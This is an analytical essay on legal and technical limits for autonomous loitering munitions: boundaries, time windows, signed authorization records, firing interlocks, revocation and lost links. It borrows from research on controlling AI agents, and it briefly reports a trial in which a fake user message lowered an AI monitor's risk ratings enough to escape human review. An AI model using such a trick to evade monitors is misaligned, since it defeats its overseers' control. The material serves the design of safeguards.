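Forces have also tried to keep civilians out of minefields with fences and warning signs. Boulanin and colleagues write that these measures proved ineffective, and most states agreed to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997. A boundary that depends on civilians staying outside it protects them only if they know where it is and don't have to cross it, as a farmer might to reach the fields.

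### The headquarters complex

In some places, people could choose targets largely by setting a boundary. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), the working paper that Deveraux cites, describes a weapon programmed to operate only within certain geographic boundaries. If that area is itself a military objective, such as an enemy headquarters complex, the paper treats using the weapon there as analogous to firing artillery at the same area. People make the legal assessment when they choose the boundary, so the weapon does not have to.

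The analogy holds for the buildings and equipment of a working headquarters. Gunners do not identify each lorry in the car park before shelling the site. But a boundary around a military objective does not make everyone inside it a lawful target. Civilian cooks and technicians remain civilians, and the commander has to count the expected harm to them when judging proportionality. Wounded soldiers, prisoners and medical staff also keep their protection. If the complex has a sick bay, the commander's staff needs to mark it as a protected site or choose a weapon that can avoid it.

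The boundary must also follow the real edge of the complex. A boundary copied from an old map would have enclosed the school at Minab. Nor can planners draw a larger box around several headquarters buildings in a town, because Additional Protocol I forbids bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town or village as one.

Artillery shells usually land within a minute or two of firing. A loitering munition may attack most of an hour after launch, by which time the staff officers at the target may have left and prisoners may have arrived. In the same paper, the United States says that even an attack on an authorized target can be "unintended" if the facts change significantly between authorization and engagement, for example because the parties have negotiated a cease-fire. The comparison with artillery therefore works best when the time window is short.

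Jensen argues that the rules on precautions require a particular analysis but do not say that a human must do it, and that a machine might one day do it as well or better. He still holds that the duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians applies throughout an operation. A munition that can only compare coordinates with a stored boundary cannot do this analysis. Even on Jensen's permissive reading, somebody would then have to find out who is in the complex, late enough that the answer is still true when the weapon strikes.

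The place where a boundary has the best legal justification may also be too small for the munition to find reliably without satellite signals. Suppose the complex is a square 1 km on each side and the munition's position drifts by 20 metres a minute, as before. After 25 minutes the margin is 500 metres on every side, which leaves no usable area.

The radar mission has a large area to work in, but the same justification does not apply because the countryside in the box is not a military objective. The American paper gives a separate example for this case, in which sensors look for signals "generally not found naturally or among civilian objects", such as the emissions of enemy radars. The target profile then has to separate lawful targets from everything else. The boundary and the time window limit where and when the munition can strike the wrong target if the profile fails.

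### Where the limits fail

The conditions that make commanders want autonomous weapons also make satellite navigation unreliable. According to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, Ukrainian intelligence believes that Russia's V2U drone navigates by comparing camera images with stored photographs of the terrain, probably because Ukrainian electronic warfare had disrupted satellite-guided weapons so effectively. This gives a munition a second way to find its position, but fog, fresh snow or a burned-out village can make the comparison unreliable.

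False satellite signals are worse than missing ones, because a munition that loses its signals can increase its margin, while one that receives false signals may apply the boundary in the wrong place. One defence is to compare independent sources of position data and forbid an attack when they disagree by more than the margin allows. The brigade's order covers this by making doubt about the munition's own position a reason to abort.

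Front lines also move. A column of vehicles at 15 km/h covers 10 km in 40 minutes, so friendly troops who were outside the box at launch could cross all of it before the window closes. The brigade commander has been told to expect no friendly troops before 15:00, which leaves a margin of 20 minutes, but the neighbouring unit may arrive early if it meets less resistance than it expected. Deveraux suggests tying the autonomous part of a mission to the timetable of the wider operation. But a munition out of contact cannot detect that an infantry company has crossed a river, so the staff has to convert such events into clock times and allow for units that run ahead of schedule.

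The staff cannot schedule civilian movements either. Boulanin and colleagues note that a force can declare and enforce an exclusion zone at sea or in the air. On land it can put up barriers and issue warnings, but they expect this to be difficult in populated areas, and it does not release the users from their legal duties in an attack. The brigade could hardly fence off 100 square kilometres of enemy-held countryside, and a warning would also reach the radar crews. But it can choose when to launch. If one vehicle entered the area every ten minutes at night and three entered every minute in the afternoon, a forty-minute search would meet 44 other vehicles at night instead of 160. Both totals include 40 vehicles that were already there, and some of those might have people asleep inside.

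The remaining weakness is that people choose the limits and have reasons to choose generous ones. A long time window saves the staff from requesting authorization again if the launch is late, and a large area makes up for poor intelligence. Neither Directive 3000.09 nor any treaty sets a maximum for either.

The cost of missiles used to discourage wide searches. Deveraux, drawing on Scharre's work, explains that commanders were reluctant to fire an expensive missile such as the anti-ship Tomahawk unless they already had a good idea where the target was. He expects cheap drones to remove that reluctance, because a force could afford to lose hundreds of them. Commanders will then have less financial reason to limit the search area.

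The brigade could base the window on the fact most likely to change first. If the staff can rely on what a drone saw at the farmhouse for only 20 minutes, the window should close within 20 minutes of the drone's flight, even if the munition's battery and the division's delegation would allow longer. If the munition finds no radar in that time, the commander can look at the farmhouse again and decide whether to send another munition.

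## Checking the authorization at the moment of launch

The target, box and time window chosen by the brigade commander protect people only if something checks them against what the munition is about to do. One way to do this is to load the order into the weapon as an authorization record and put an interlock between the targeting software and the firing circuit. The targeting software can then only request a release, and the interlock blocks it unless the request meets every condition in the record.

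The request lists the munition's serial number, its software version, the mission number, the target the software has matched, the target's estimated position and the time the munition would hit it. The record contains the commander's limits on each of these and the signatures that show where the authority came from.

### Signatures and delegations

A digital signature uses two mathematically linked keys. The commander's device reduces the record to a digest, a short number that changes if anyone alters a single character, and signs the digest with a private key that only the commander controls. The interlock checks the signature with the matching public key, which cannot create signatures. If someone changes 14:40 to 16:40 after the commander signs, the digest no longer matches and the check fails. An enemy who captures the munition and reads its memory finds only public keys and cannot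 use them to sign new orders.

*LAP* (2026), a protocol for AI agents that run laboratory instruments, uses this method for hazardous experiments. A human or policy authority signs a token containing a digest of the exact settings approved, and the instrument does nothing if it receives different settings. An agent with permission to heat a sample to 80 degrees therefore cannot use the same token to heat it to 300.

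The brigade commander's signature proves who signed the record, but the interlock also has to establish that this commander had release authority. Technicians can install the theatre commander's public key before the munition leaves the depot. The theatre commander then signs a delegation to the division commander, who signs a narrower one to the brigade commander, who signs the record. *AgentCap* (2026), a design for controlling software agents, has the verifier start with the last grant and work back to the first. At each step it checks the signature, whether the grant stayed within the one above it and whether anyone has revoked it. For two of the limits in the radar mission, the comparison is:

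- targets: one radar model ⊆ all air-defence radars ⊆ radars and rocket launchers
- search time: 40 minutes ≤ 60 minutes ≤ 120 minutes

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". A grant must stay within the one above it in every respect. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) states this rule formally. If the brigade commander ordered a ninety-minute search of a very small box, the check would fail because the small area would not make up for the extra half hour.

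A list of everyone who passed the authority on is not enough to show that a launch is authorized. *Bounded Agents* (2026) makes this point about common internet standards, which can record who acted for whom without computing or enforcing any reduction in authority at each step. A munition that relied on such a list could give investigators a record of the theatre, division and brigade commanders' involvement even though the brigade had exceeded its limits.

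### Using a permission once

Every copy of a signed record carries the same valid signature. If a crew loaded the brigade's record into ten munitions, all ten signatures would pass. The order allows one launch and one attack, so the interlock must also check whether the munition has already used them.

In *LAP*, each token has a unique number. The instrument keeps each accepted number on a list until its token expires, and rejects any repeat. Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Intent to Execution Grant* that a unique number alone would not be enough, because two requests that arrive together could both pass the check before the permission is marked as used. The system has to check the permission and mark it as used in one indivisible step. In their scheme, a permission starts as "issued" and ends as "consumed", "expired" or "revoked", and can never go back. They tested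 a small version for financial transfers by sending 32 simultaneous requests to use one permission. In each of 100 trials, exactly one request succeeded.

That test used a single shared store that every request could reach, which two launchers without a link don't have. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) points out that two holders can have the same narrow permission when only one use remains, and narrowing it further offline cannot determine which of them may use it. For the radar mission, the commander can solve this easily by writing one munition's serial number into the record, so that a copy in any other munition fails the identity check. If the named munition fails its self-test at 13:59, however, the commander has to sign a new record for another one.

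A launch also differs from a bank transfer in that nobody can undo it, so it is safer for the interlock to mark the launch permission as used before the motor ignites. If the interlock marked it afterwards, a badly timed fault could leave a permission that works twice. The drawback of marking it first is that if the motor then fails to ignite, for example because power is lost, the permission is gone while the munition is still in its tube, and the crew must go back to the commander for another.

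### One logical "and"

The interlock's rule for an attack can be a single expression:

Release = Weapon ∧ Mission ∧ Genuine ∧ Delegated ∧ Unexpired ∧ Unrevoked ∧ Unspent ∧ Target ∧ Place ∧ Time

The symbol ∧ means "and", so the result is true only if all ten terms are true. A term that the interlock cannot evaluate counts as false.

Suppose the munition launches at 14:00, immediately loses its satellite signals, and detects a radar 3 km away at 14:26. At 30 metres per second, it needs 100 seconds to reach it. Now suppose instead that it first detects a radar at 14:39, at the same distance.

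| Term | Condition | Match at 14:26 | Match at 14:39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon | Serial number and software version are those in the record | True | True |
| Mission | Mission number is the one in the record | True | True |
| Genuine | The signature on the record is valid | True | True |
| Delegated | Every delegation stayed within the one above it | True | True |
| Unexpired | The record is valid at the moment of the check | True | True |
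| Unrevoked | No recall order has reached the munition | True | True |
| Unspent | The munition has not used its one attack | True | True |
| Target | The match is the named radar model, transmitting, and above the threshold | True | True |
| Place | The radar is inside the engagement area by more than the possible position error | True (2.1 km inside; error up to 0.6 km) | True (1.5 km inside; error up to 0.9 km) |
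| Time | Impact falls within the window | True (14:27:40) | False (14:40:40) |
| **Result** | | **Allow** | **Deny** |

At 14:39 the record has not expired, but the munition would arrive 40 seconds after the window closes. The interlock therefore blocks the attack, even though nine terms are true.

A correct platform identity makes only the first term true. At 13:55 the munition passed all its technical checks while the commander was still undecided. If someone had pressed the launch button then, the interlock would have found the right munition running the right software but no record to compare it with, so all the other terms would have counted as false. *ARC* (2026), a scheme for governing robots, likewise separates permission from the machine by classifying "grants, not robots". Each grant covers one identified robot, one class of task and one site, so a robot permitted to work by itself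 in a warehouse needs a different grant to work in a care home, even though its abilities are the same.

The software version belongs in the identity term because an update can change what the munition recognizes as a radar. If technicians install new software at 13:50, a record that names the old version no longer covers the munition, and the commander has to decide whether the new version is acceptable.

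Some systems add up risk scores instead of requiring every condition to hold (the "and" rule). With ten equally weighted terms and a pass mark of 90%, the munition would have attacked at 14:39. In *Trust Is Not a Score*, Zabolotnii (2026) compared the two methods on 174 invented cases in which an AI coding agent tried to write to a file. The scoring rule, using example weights and a threshold from published material, let through 56 of the 63 actions it should have blocked. With better settings, chosen after the fact, it matched the "and" rule in every case. Zabolotnii proves that, under a few simple conditions, the two rules agree only if the threshold is low enough for any single warning to block the action. A designer who tunes a score until it is safe has therefore rebuilt the "and" rule in a form that is easier to loosen later.

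### Keeping the interlock apart from the targeting software

The targeting software is large, and part of it may be trained on examples, so nobody can test its response to every possible input. The interlock only has to compare numbers, check signatures and record what the munition has used, so engineers can make it small enough to test thoroughly. They also don't have to change it when they retrain the targeting software. If one program did both jobs, a single fault or successful intrusion could both produce a false match and approve it.

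A learned program is also a poor choice for the interlock because it is much easier to manipulate than a simple comparison of two times, such as 14:40:40 and 14:40:00. Zabolotnii cites a trial in which a language model rated the danger of an AI agent's actions out of ten, and any rating of 3 or more paused the action until a human decided. When testers added a fake message from the user, the average rating of a harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7. In 12 of 30 runs, the rating fell below 3, too low to pause the action.

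The firing circuit must receive power and commands only through the interlock. Otherwise the targeting software could bypass the interlock, even if the two are in separate boxes. The interlock must also resist tampering by its own side, since a crew under fire has good reasons to want to launch a munition that the interlock has blocked. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which discusses weapons with built-in limits on their use, says their decision logic must withstand deception by the operator as well as by adversaries.

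Even a well-protected interlock may depend on information from the targeting software. The "target" term is true when that software reports a match with the named radar, even if the report is wrong. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a literature review, uses "silent failure" for cases in which a machine acts confidently on a false picture of the world. In one example, a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 metres per second needs 0.95 metres to stop. An obstruction reduces the clearance it can rely on to 0.8 metres, but an old map shows a clear aisle. Every check based on the map passes, so the robot keeps moving.

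Or's remedy is to make the reliability of the robot's information a separate condition, and to allow an action only if it would be safe for every position the robot might occupy. The "place" term already does this by subtracting the possible drift. A designer could protect the "target" term similarly by giving the interlock its own simple radio receiver to check for a signal on the radar's frequency. A second receiver adds cost and weight, and it will not help if the profile itself is wrong.

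### Before launch and before each attack

The launcher and the munition need separate checks because different information is available to each. At 14:00 nobody has found a radar, so the launcher's interlock can check the target only by confirming that the profile in the munition's memory matches the one in the record. Its "place" term covers the launch position and the planned route, and its "unspent" term covers the single permitted launch. When the munition finds a match, its own interlock applies the table above.

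A force could save money by fitting interlocks only to launchers, which it reuses. But then only the targeting software would enforce the order after launch. If only the munition had an interlock, a crew could launch it without permission, and it could crash on someone without ever sending an attack request.

The recent proposals for software agents differ over how precisely a permission must describe an action, which matters more for the attack than for the launch. Wu and colleagues require one fully specified action. If any important detail, such as the target, is left to be chosen later, their basic scheme treats the result as a different action that needs a new decision. They leave sets of possible actions to a future extension. The launch fits the basic scheme because the commander can name the munition, the launcher and the time. Permission to attack "any radar of this model in this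 box" does not fit, so somebody would have to approve the particular radar at 14:26, which would require a working link and make the weapon semi-autonomous.

For the radar mission, the record therefore has to describe a set of permitted attacks, and the interlock checks whether each match belongs to that set. This gives the commander less control than permitting one exact action. The interlock can confirm that an attack is in the permitted set, but the commander never considered the specific radar being attacked.

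The proposals also disagree about which changes should cancel a permission. Wu and colleagues cancel it if any of the evidence or context behind the decision has changed. If a new report on the farmhouse replaced the old one at 13:58, the permission would lapse, even if only the wording differed. This rule is safe, but in a busy headquarters it could stop many launches for no good reason.

Shajari's system cancels a permission only when a change affects what the agent may do. It gives each state of an agent's authority a version number. In one example, a trading agent gets approval for an order under version 41, and the order joins a queue. New evidence then lowers the agent's trading limit and creates version 42. When the order reaches the front of the queue, a final check rejects it before it reaches the market, although nobody has edited the rules. In the brigade's case, a report might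 arrive at 13:59 that the neighbouring unit was about to enter the box early. The commander's software would narrow the area, and the launcher would refuse the launch already waiting under the old version.

Shajari tested this only in simulated trading. It also works only if the new version number reaches the check in time. A launcher beside the headquarters can receive it in seconds, but a munition already over the box and out of contact has only the record it was launched with.

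### AULA

The Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), a proposal Blycha and colleagues published in November 2026, comes closest to the design above. It divides a mission plan's signed, coded rules into "edge clauses", which run on a dedicated chip inside the machine, and "cloud clauses", which run on a server.

The search-and-rescue drone in the worked example flies in mountains where it will probably lose its link. Its chip checks every manoeuvre against four edge clauses and blocks any that violates them, with or without a connection. When the drone reconnects, it sends its records to the server, which checks them against two cloud clauses. By then the drone has already acted, so the cloud clauses can detect a breach but not prevent one. In the radar mission, the limits on target, place and time would all have to be edge clauses.

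AULA's interlock confirms that the machine matches its entry in an official register. It then produces one of four results: allow, deny, escalate to a named person, or forward to another server. A machine-learning component may change "allow" to "deny" or request another approval, but it cannot change "deny" to "allow". A munition that has lost its link cannot escalate or forward, so both results would have to be treated as "deny".

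AULA's joint approval for chosen classes of engagement would use separate interlocks, administered by different people. A commander and a legal officer, for example, would each have one. Each interlock would contribute part of a credential only after its own check had passed, and the weapon could act only after enough parts had been joined. But if the munition was out of contact at 14:26, neither officer could contribute then. They would have to contribute before 14:00, so they would be jointly approving the launch and every attack it permitted. If both had read the same faulty map, the second approval would add little.

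Blycha and colleagues describe their strongest security statements as design claims that still need a formal specification and a threat model (an account of what an attacker might try). They acknowledge that an interlock could forge or suppress its own records. Simulations comparing AULA with ordinary controls are under way, but the results have not appeared. Search and rescue is also an easier case than lethal weapons, because a drone that stops in uncertain cases has usually done no harm, and its rules do not have to distinguish a radar from a lorry. Their later paper on lethal weapons will have to address both difficulties.

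### Nuclear locks and fielded weapons

The best-known lock against unauthorized use is the permissive action link on American nuclear weapons. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a safety manual, describes it as a device in the warhead that enables the circuitry that prepares the weapon to detonate only after it receives a code. Other locks are built into the weapon system, such as the code that intercontinental missiles need before launch. Forces can also store critical parts separately until an authorizing message arrives.

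The manual also describes a joint approval that people carry out. When an allied unit is to deliver an American weapon, NATO commanders send that unit the mission authority, and American commanders send the American troops guarding the weapon the authority to transfer and release it. The guards hand over the weapon only after a valid order has come through both channels.

A permissive action link prevents a weapon from being armed without a code. According to the manual, the code does not specify a target, place, time of attack or mission, which the crew takes from separate orders. The US Department of State's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975) accurately calls the devices "electro-mechanical supplements to the administrative controls" over nuclear weapons. In the radar mission, a code would show that someone with release authority had agreed to a launch, but it would work just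 as well if the crew had loaded yesterday's box.

The American military resisted these locks for a long time, but came to accept them because they let it spread weapons out in a crisis without losing control of them. Interlocks on conventional munitions might have the same appeal. A division commander may be willing to send more of a brigade's munitions forward knowing that they cannot launch without a valid record.

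Public sources do not appear to describe any fielded conventional weapon with a separate interlock that checks a signed record of the particular mission before each release. One may exist, because armed forces rarely publish how their weapons process orders. Fielded weapons do carry limits that people set in advance. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) gives the example of the LRASM, an American anti-ship missile that can select a ship from a group within highly specific parameters. Such parameters limit what the missile attacks, but loading them does not prove that a commander with the right authority approved them.

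Research on the necessary hardware is at an early stage. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers secure devices that could verify or enforce rules on AI chips. It suggests that strong guarantees of this kind could be extremely valuable for maintaining the chain of command over military systems, but calls adapting its devices to such systems "still quite speculative".

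### Keys, clocks and wrongful blocks

All ten terms can be true of an unlawful or foolish attack. If the staff left the farmhouse off the map, the commander's signature is still genuine, the box is still within the brigade's sector, and the interlock allows the attack. Blycha and colleagues accept that their system cannot stop an officer from approving a plan without reading it properly. Zabolotnii got a similar result on 124 new cases written by a different AI model that had not seen the rules. The "and" rule let through 35 of the 79 actions it should have blocked, because none of its conditions covered what was wrong with them. The scoring rule with the better settings also let through 35.

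The signing keys need protection in combat. A brigade headquarters may move several times a day, and the enemy may capture it. Anyone who takes a working key, along with the PIN or card that protects it, could sign orders that the brigade's munitions would accept. The division can limit the damage by issuing delegations that last only a day. A stolen key then becomes useless within a day, but so does the brigade's own key if jamming has cut the brigade off from the division. An isolated brigade may need its munitions most at that point, so the division has to choose which risk to accept.

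People also bypass inconvenient locks. American missile silos reportedly had an unlock code of eight zeros for years, although the Air Force has denied it. A brigade could similarly bypass its launch authorization check by leaving the commander's key in a shared computer so that the night shift doesn't have to wake anyone to approve a launch.

The "unexpired" and "time" terms both depend on a clock. The munition can copy the launcher's clock just before launch, but the launcher may have gone days without a reliable time signal or received a false one. If the launcher's clock is an hour slow, the munition will attack at 15:20 when its own clock reads 14:20, and by then the neighbouring unit may be in the box. Comparing the launcher's clock with an independent one before launch would catch most such errors. If the two disagree by more than a few seconds, the interlock should treat the time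 as unknown and block the launch.

Each added condition is another thing that can fail when the attack is lawful and urgent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the ten terms wrongly comes out false 1% of the time, and that these errors are independent. The chance that a proper request passes is

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90,

so the interlock would wrongly block about one proper attack in ten. A second interlock with the same error rate would make a wrongful release less likely if both had to agree, but it would raise the share of wrongful blocks to about 18%.

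The brigade could tolerate one failure in ten, because it would lose a munition and perhaps the chance to hit one radar. For a ship under missile attack, the same rate could be fatal. The captain could instead sign a broader record that covers any incoming missile in a given sector for a whole watch. The interlock could then check the signature and the delegations when the watch begins, and check only the target, place and time in the last few seconds. *AgentCap* would not permit this shortcut, because its verifier never relies on an earlier finding that a grant was valid. On a ship, however, the crew can hear directly if the captain withdraws the order.

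The ship could also have a manual override, operated by a named officer. An override is easier to justify on a ship, where the officer can see the radar picture and the targets are missiles, than for a munition searching the countryside for radars. If crews start using the override every week, the engineers should repair the interlock before fitting it to anything else.

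## Lost links, changed conditions and withdrawn permission

Once the brigade's munition is in the air, its interlock checks each possible attack against the record the commander signed before launch, but conditions in the box may have changed since then. Suppose the staff learns at 14:21 that two buses carrying evacuees have broken down on a road inside the box. The record contains nothing about buses, so if the munition finds a radar beside them, all ten terms can still be true. The attack will then go ahead unless the permission runs out first or somebody withdraws it.

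### Expiry, revocation and renewal

With expiry, a permission ends at a time the commander set in advance. The munition needs only a working clock for this, so an enemy who jams the link cannot extend the permission past 14:40. But the commander chose 14:40 before anyone knew about the buses, and the munition may still attack for another 19 minutes.

Revocation is the withdrawal of an authorization before it expires. The commander signs a recall order that names the mission, the interlock checks the signature, and the "unrevoked" term becomes false. This takes seconds over a working link, but the order never arrives without one. Some weapons could not receive a recall order at all. The Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July apparently had no antenna for contacting an operator, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay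 in Control*.

A recall order may not get through even when the link seems to work, so the munition should send back a signed acknowledgement. Until the acknowledgement arrives, the staff should treat the munition as still searching and keep friendly troops out of the box. A recall order can also come too late, because the munition can no longer turn away in the last seconds of a dive.

Under a third method, the commander renews permission every five minutes, and it lapses if the next renewal does not arrive. The table shows when permission to attack would end under each method if renewals went out at 14:00, 14:05 and so on.

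| Method | Link works throughout | Link fails at 14:12 |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry alone | 14:40 | 14:40 |
| Expiry and revocation | Seconds after the staff sends a recall order at 14:21 | 14:40 |
| Expiry and renewal | 14:25, because the staff does not renew again | 14:15, before anyone has heard about the buses |

Requiring renewal sets the tightest limit, because permission expires at most five minutes after commanders learn of a reason to withdraw it. But it also lets an enemy end the mission by jamming the link for a few minutes, and the brigade chose an autonomous weapon because it expected jamming. The brigade's order allows up to 40 minutes without contact, so it effectively does not require renewal.

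A compromise is to narrow the permission in steps. For instance, after ten minutes without contact, the munition might lose permission to attack within a kilometre of any building. After twenty, it might have to leave the part of the box that the neighbouring unit will enter first.

### When an attack becomes unlawful

Additional Protocol I requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended once it "becomes apparent" that the attack would be unlawful. At 14:21 the danger to the buses is apparent to the staff, but they may have no link to the munition. The munition could still break off the attack, but its only sensor for targets is a radio receiver, so it could not detect the buses even with much better software.

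If the staff send a recall order at once at 14:21 and keep trying, they have probably met their legal duty, because the law does not demand the impossible. But the duty to take precautions also covers the choice of weapon, and at 14:00 the commander chose one that might be impossible to recall. The commander should treat that risk as a reason against using it, and shorten the window or choose another weapon if the roads are busy.

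Expiry therefore only partly replaces the duty to cancel. It ends lawful attacks as well as unlawful ones, and it does not protect the buses before 14:40.

### Oktenli's rule for regaining permission

The munition can detect some changes itself, such as a failed sensor or uncertainty about its position. In an August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, independent researcher Burak Oktenli proposed a way to handle such changes. He uses "permission state" to mean the actions a weapon's software may take at a given moment without new human input. The weapon has no legal authority of its own, so the permission state describes only what the software may do under the commander's order.

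Oktenli focuses mainly on how a weapon regains a permission it has lost. Suppose jamming cuts a munition's link, disrupts its navigation and clutters its sensor picture, and the software correctly stops it from attacking. Then the munition receives one clean position update. If the software treats recovery as the reverse of failure, that update alone could restore full permission. Oktenli's rule is "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately", and it has four parts.

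Designers first list the conditions for each kind of action, such as navigating, transmitting, tracking a target or attacking it. Flying home might require only a rough position, while an attack might also require a properly working sensor and a recent target match. Lawyers and commanders examine these conditions before the military fields the weapon.

When a required condition fails, the software immediately removes the actions that depend on it. It restores them only after good evidence has lasted for some time, an independent source has confirmed it, an operator has given fresh input, or some combination of these. One clean reading after thirty seconds of corrupted ones should not be enough to restore them.

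A restored permission then applies only to the sensor data, software version, position estimate, rules in force and target track on which it was based. A target track is the weapon's running record of one object's position and movement. If the munition regains permission while tracking one radar and then switches to another, it has to qualify again. Engineers could not apply this rule too literally, because sensor data changes many times a second. A workable version would check each new reading and keep the permission only while the readings support the same track.

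Finally, testers try to make the weapon regain permission too early. They subject it to interference and plot its permission state over time, looking for permissions that narrow too late, return too early or switch rapidly on and off. They also check whether old evidence still counts after the software version changes.

Oktenli would let the numbers vary, since a short-range defence against a mass attack needs a faster recovery than a loitering munition near civilians. He points out that the Pentagon's testing manual already calls for trials under electronic attack and in degraded states, but does not explicitly make the permission state over time a standard measure. Directive 3000.09 comes close to doing so. The Department of Defense defines a "state transition matrix", which shows how a system can move between operating states, and changes to the matrix may require a new operational test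 of the whole system.

The article presents a design argument without test results. Its central distinction between losing and regaining permission still makes sense for the radar mission, because the brigade may miss a target if permission is wrongly lost, but someone may be killed if it is wrongly regained.

### Two thresholds and a wait

Engineers use the term hysteresis for setting different thresholds for losing and regaining a state. For example, a thermostat might turn the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 so that it doesn't switch constantly around 20.

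Under the brigade's order, doubt about the munition's position ends the mission, so the order needs no rule for resuming attacks. A commander might find that wasteful if the jamming lasts only a minute. Suppose a revised order lets the munition suspend attacks and resume them later. The munition compares its satellite position with the position it calculates from its own movements. It loses permission to attack if the two differ by more than 300 metres, and regains it only after they have stayed within 200 metres of each other for three minutes.

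| Time | Event | One threshold, no wait | Two thresholds and a wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:12:00 | The link fails and the satellite position jumps 600 m | Permission to attack ends | Permission to attack ends |
| 14:15:00 | The link returns and the positions agree to within 50 m | Permission returns | Three-minute count begins |
| 14:15:20 | Both fail again | Permission ends | Count goes back to zero |
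| 14:18:00 | Satellite navigation returns and stays within 200 m | Permission returns | New count begins |
| 14:21:00 | The positions have agreed for three minutes | Permission continues | Permission returns |
| 14:40:00 | The window closes | Permission expires | Permission expires |

With one threshold, the munition could attack during the twenty seconds after 14:15. It needs only 17 seconds to reach a radar 500 metres away, so it could find one at 14:15:02 and hit it before the signals failed again. The second rule prevents this, but it would also stop the munition from attacking a genuine radar at 14:19. Three minutes of agreement is weak evidence if both position estimates share the same error, so Oktenli also suggests independent confirmation.

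The link's twenty-second return at 14:15 would still be useful, because that is ample time to send a short recall order, which the munition should obey immediately. The commander could not restore permission as easily by message, because the commander cannot tell the munition where it is.

### What the munition does instead

A munition that loses permission to attack is still in the air with a warhead. The commander has to decide before launch what the munition will do in that case, much as Devitt's advance control directive would require.

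| Fallback | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Return to a designated place | Takes the warhead away from the target area | With poor navigation, the munition may come down among friendly troops or civilians |
| Wait | Lets the link or navigation recover | Uses up the battery while the commander's information gets older |
| Keep watching | Preserves the target track for a later decision | The munition cannot report what it finds until the link returns |
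| Self-destruct | Prevents a later attack and keeps the munition from the enemy | Fragments may hurt people below |
| Continue under the original order | Completes the mission despite jamming | Nobody can cancel the attack |

Some of these work in sequence. In a June article for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli proposed that a weapon pause for a limited time before a high-stakes action and abort if it has not received authority by then. The brigade's munition could watch a radar for five minutes and then leave for the designated ground. It must keep enough battery for that flight, which takes another five minutes if the ground is 9 km away.

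Continuing an attack makes sense only if the commander's reasons for it did not depend on whatever has failed. Under the radar order, the link is expected to fail, so losing it does not by itself change the plan. Losing the link does matter if an operator was supposed to choose each target. The 2012 version of the directive, as reproduced by Lawfare, explicitly barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms that lost communications from selecting and engaging targets that an operator had not already selected. The 2023 version has no such sentence. Scharre explains that it requires a review of weapons with an autonomous mode. A weapon that starts selecting targets when its link drops would appear to have one.

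Deveraux describes the current American rule as stricter than it is. In his account, a weapon that needs new guidance and cannot get it must self-destruct or return to base. The directive requires it only to terminate the engagement or obtain operator input, so it could still wait and watch.

His practical complaint is still valid, because a duty to obtain new guidance places an extra burden on units with poor communications, which are often the ones that need autonomous weapons most. A commander can reduce the burden by approving alternatives in advance, such as a second box to search if the first proves unusable. But the staff must examine the second box as carefully as the first, and a unit in a hurry may not have time.

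### Whether jamming would protect the enemy

If a weapon loses its permission to attack when it meets interference, an enemy can protect its radars by jamming continuously. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, advises American forces to assume that their systems will have to work with denied or intermittent communications in the next major conflict, so a munition that stopped attacking whenever it was jammed would be nearly useless to the brigade. The directive does not require that much caution, as its glossary explains that minimizing failures does not mean reducing risk as far as possible by never attacking.

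Oktenli replies that the enemy will attack sensors and navigation anyway, and that leaving permissions unchanged "simply converts uncertainty into permission". He proposes that designers decide in advance what a weapon may still do in a degraded state. It might lose permission to attack but continue to navigate, track, relay data or return. Or it might keep permission to attack some classes of target if several independent onboard sensors agree.

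This answers the objection only if the weapon can still make some attacks, as it can in the radar mission. The munition recognizes a radar by its signal, which does not depend on the link or on satellite navigation. If the satellite signals simply disappear, the munition can widen its margin for drift and continue to attack well inside the box. Jamming would then protect only radars near the edges of the box or near a farmhouse. Oktenli's June article would require a person to approve strikes close to civilians, so a munition out of contact could not attack a radar there.

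Oktenli warns that intermittent interference takes fewer resources than continuous jamming, is harder to locate, and could manipulate a weapon that recovers too quickly. He does not discuss how repeated interruptions could keep a weapon with a long recovery wait from attacking at all. The enemy would keep its radar, which is better than a strike in the wrong place, but a commander who set the wait at ten minutes might never get an attack.

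### The report from Ukraine

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who heads the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told *New Scientist* about a test in which drones reportedly attacked with no link at all. His claim was published in June 2026, two years after the test. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) summarizes the drones' task as destroying anything in a given area. SOFX's *Ukraine’s AI-Powered ‘Terminator’ Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026) describes a single test of ten quadcopters near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. The quadcopters flew several kilometres to a designated area, switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode" and reportedly killed Russian soldiers.

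Accounts differ on how the drones lost contact. Homeland Security Newswire writes that they "were cut off" from their link, which could suggest jamming. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), the drones cut the link themselves. The second version fits better with a mode that the developers had programmed to start in a particular area. If it is right, the drones were following a plan to attack without contact rather than improvising after a failure.

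The evidence is thin because the claim comes from one developer with an interest in the technology, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. Tom's Hardware reports that Ukraine bans fully autonomous targeting of people in the final stage of an attack, though officials have discussed relaxing the rule with defence companies. If the account is accurate, the drones were restricted by place but hardly at all by target. Nobody could have called them off after they switched modes, so a soldier who surrendered then would have had to rely on the drones' software to recognize the surrender.

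### Who may revoke

The commander who signed an order should be able to revoke it, and so should that commander's superiors. Arguably, more people should be able to revoke an order than can authorize a launch. If the neighbouring unit enters the target area early, for example, its commander may learn of the danger before the brigade does. The captain of a ship under missile attack should let fewer people revoke an order, because a wrongful recall could lead to the loss of the ship.

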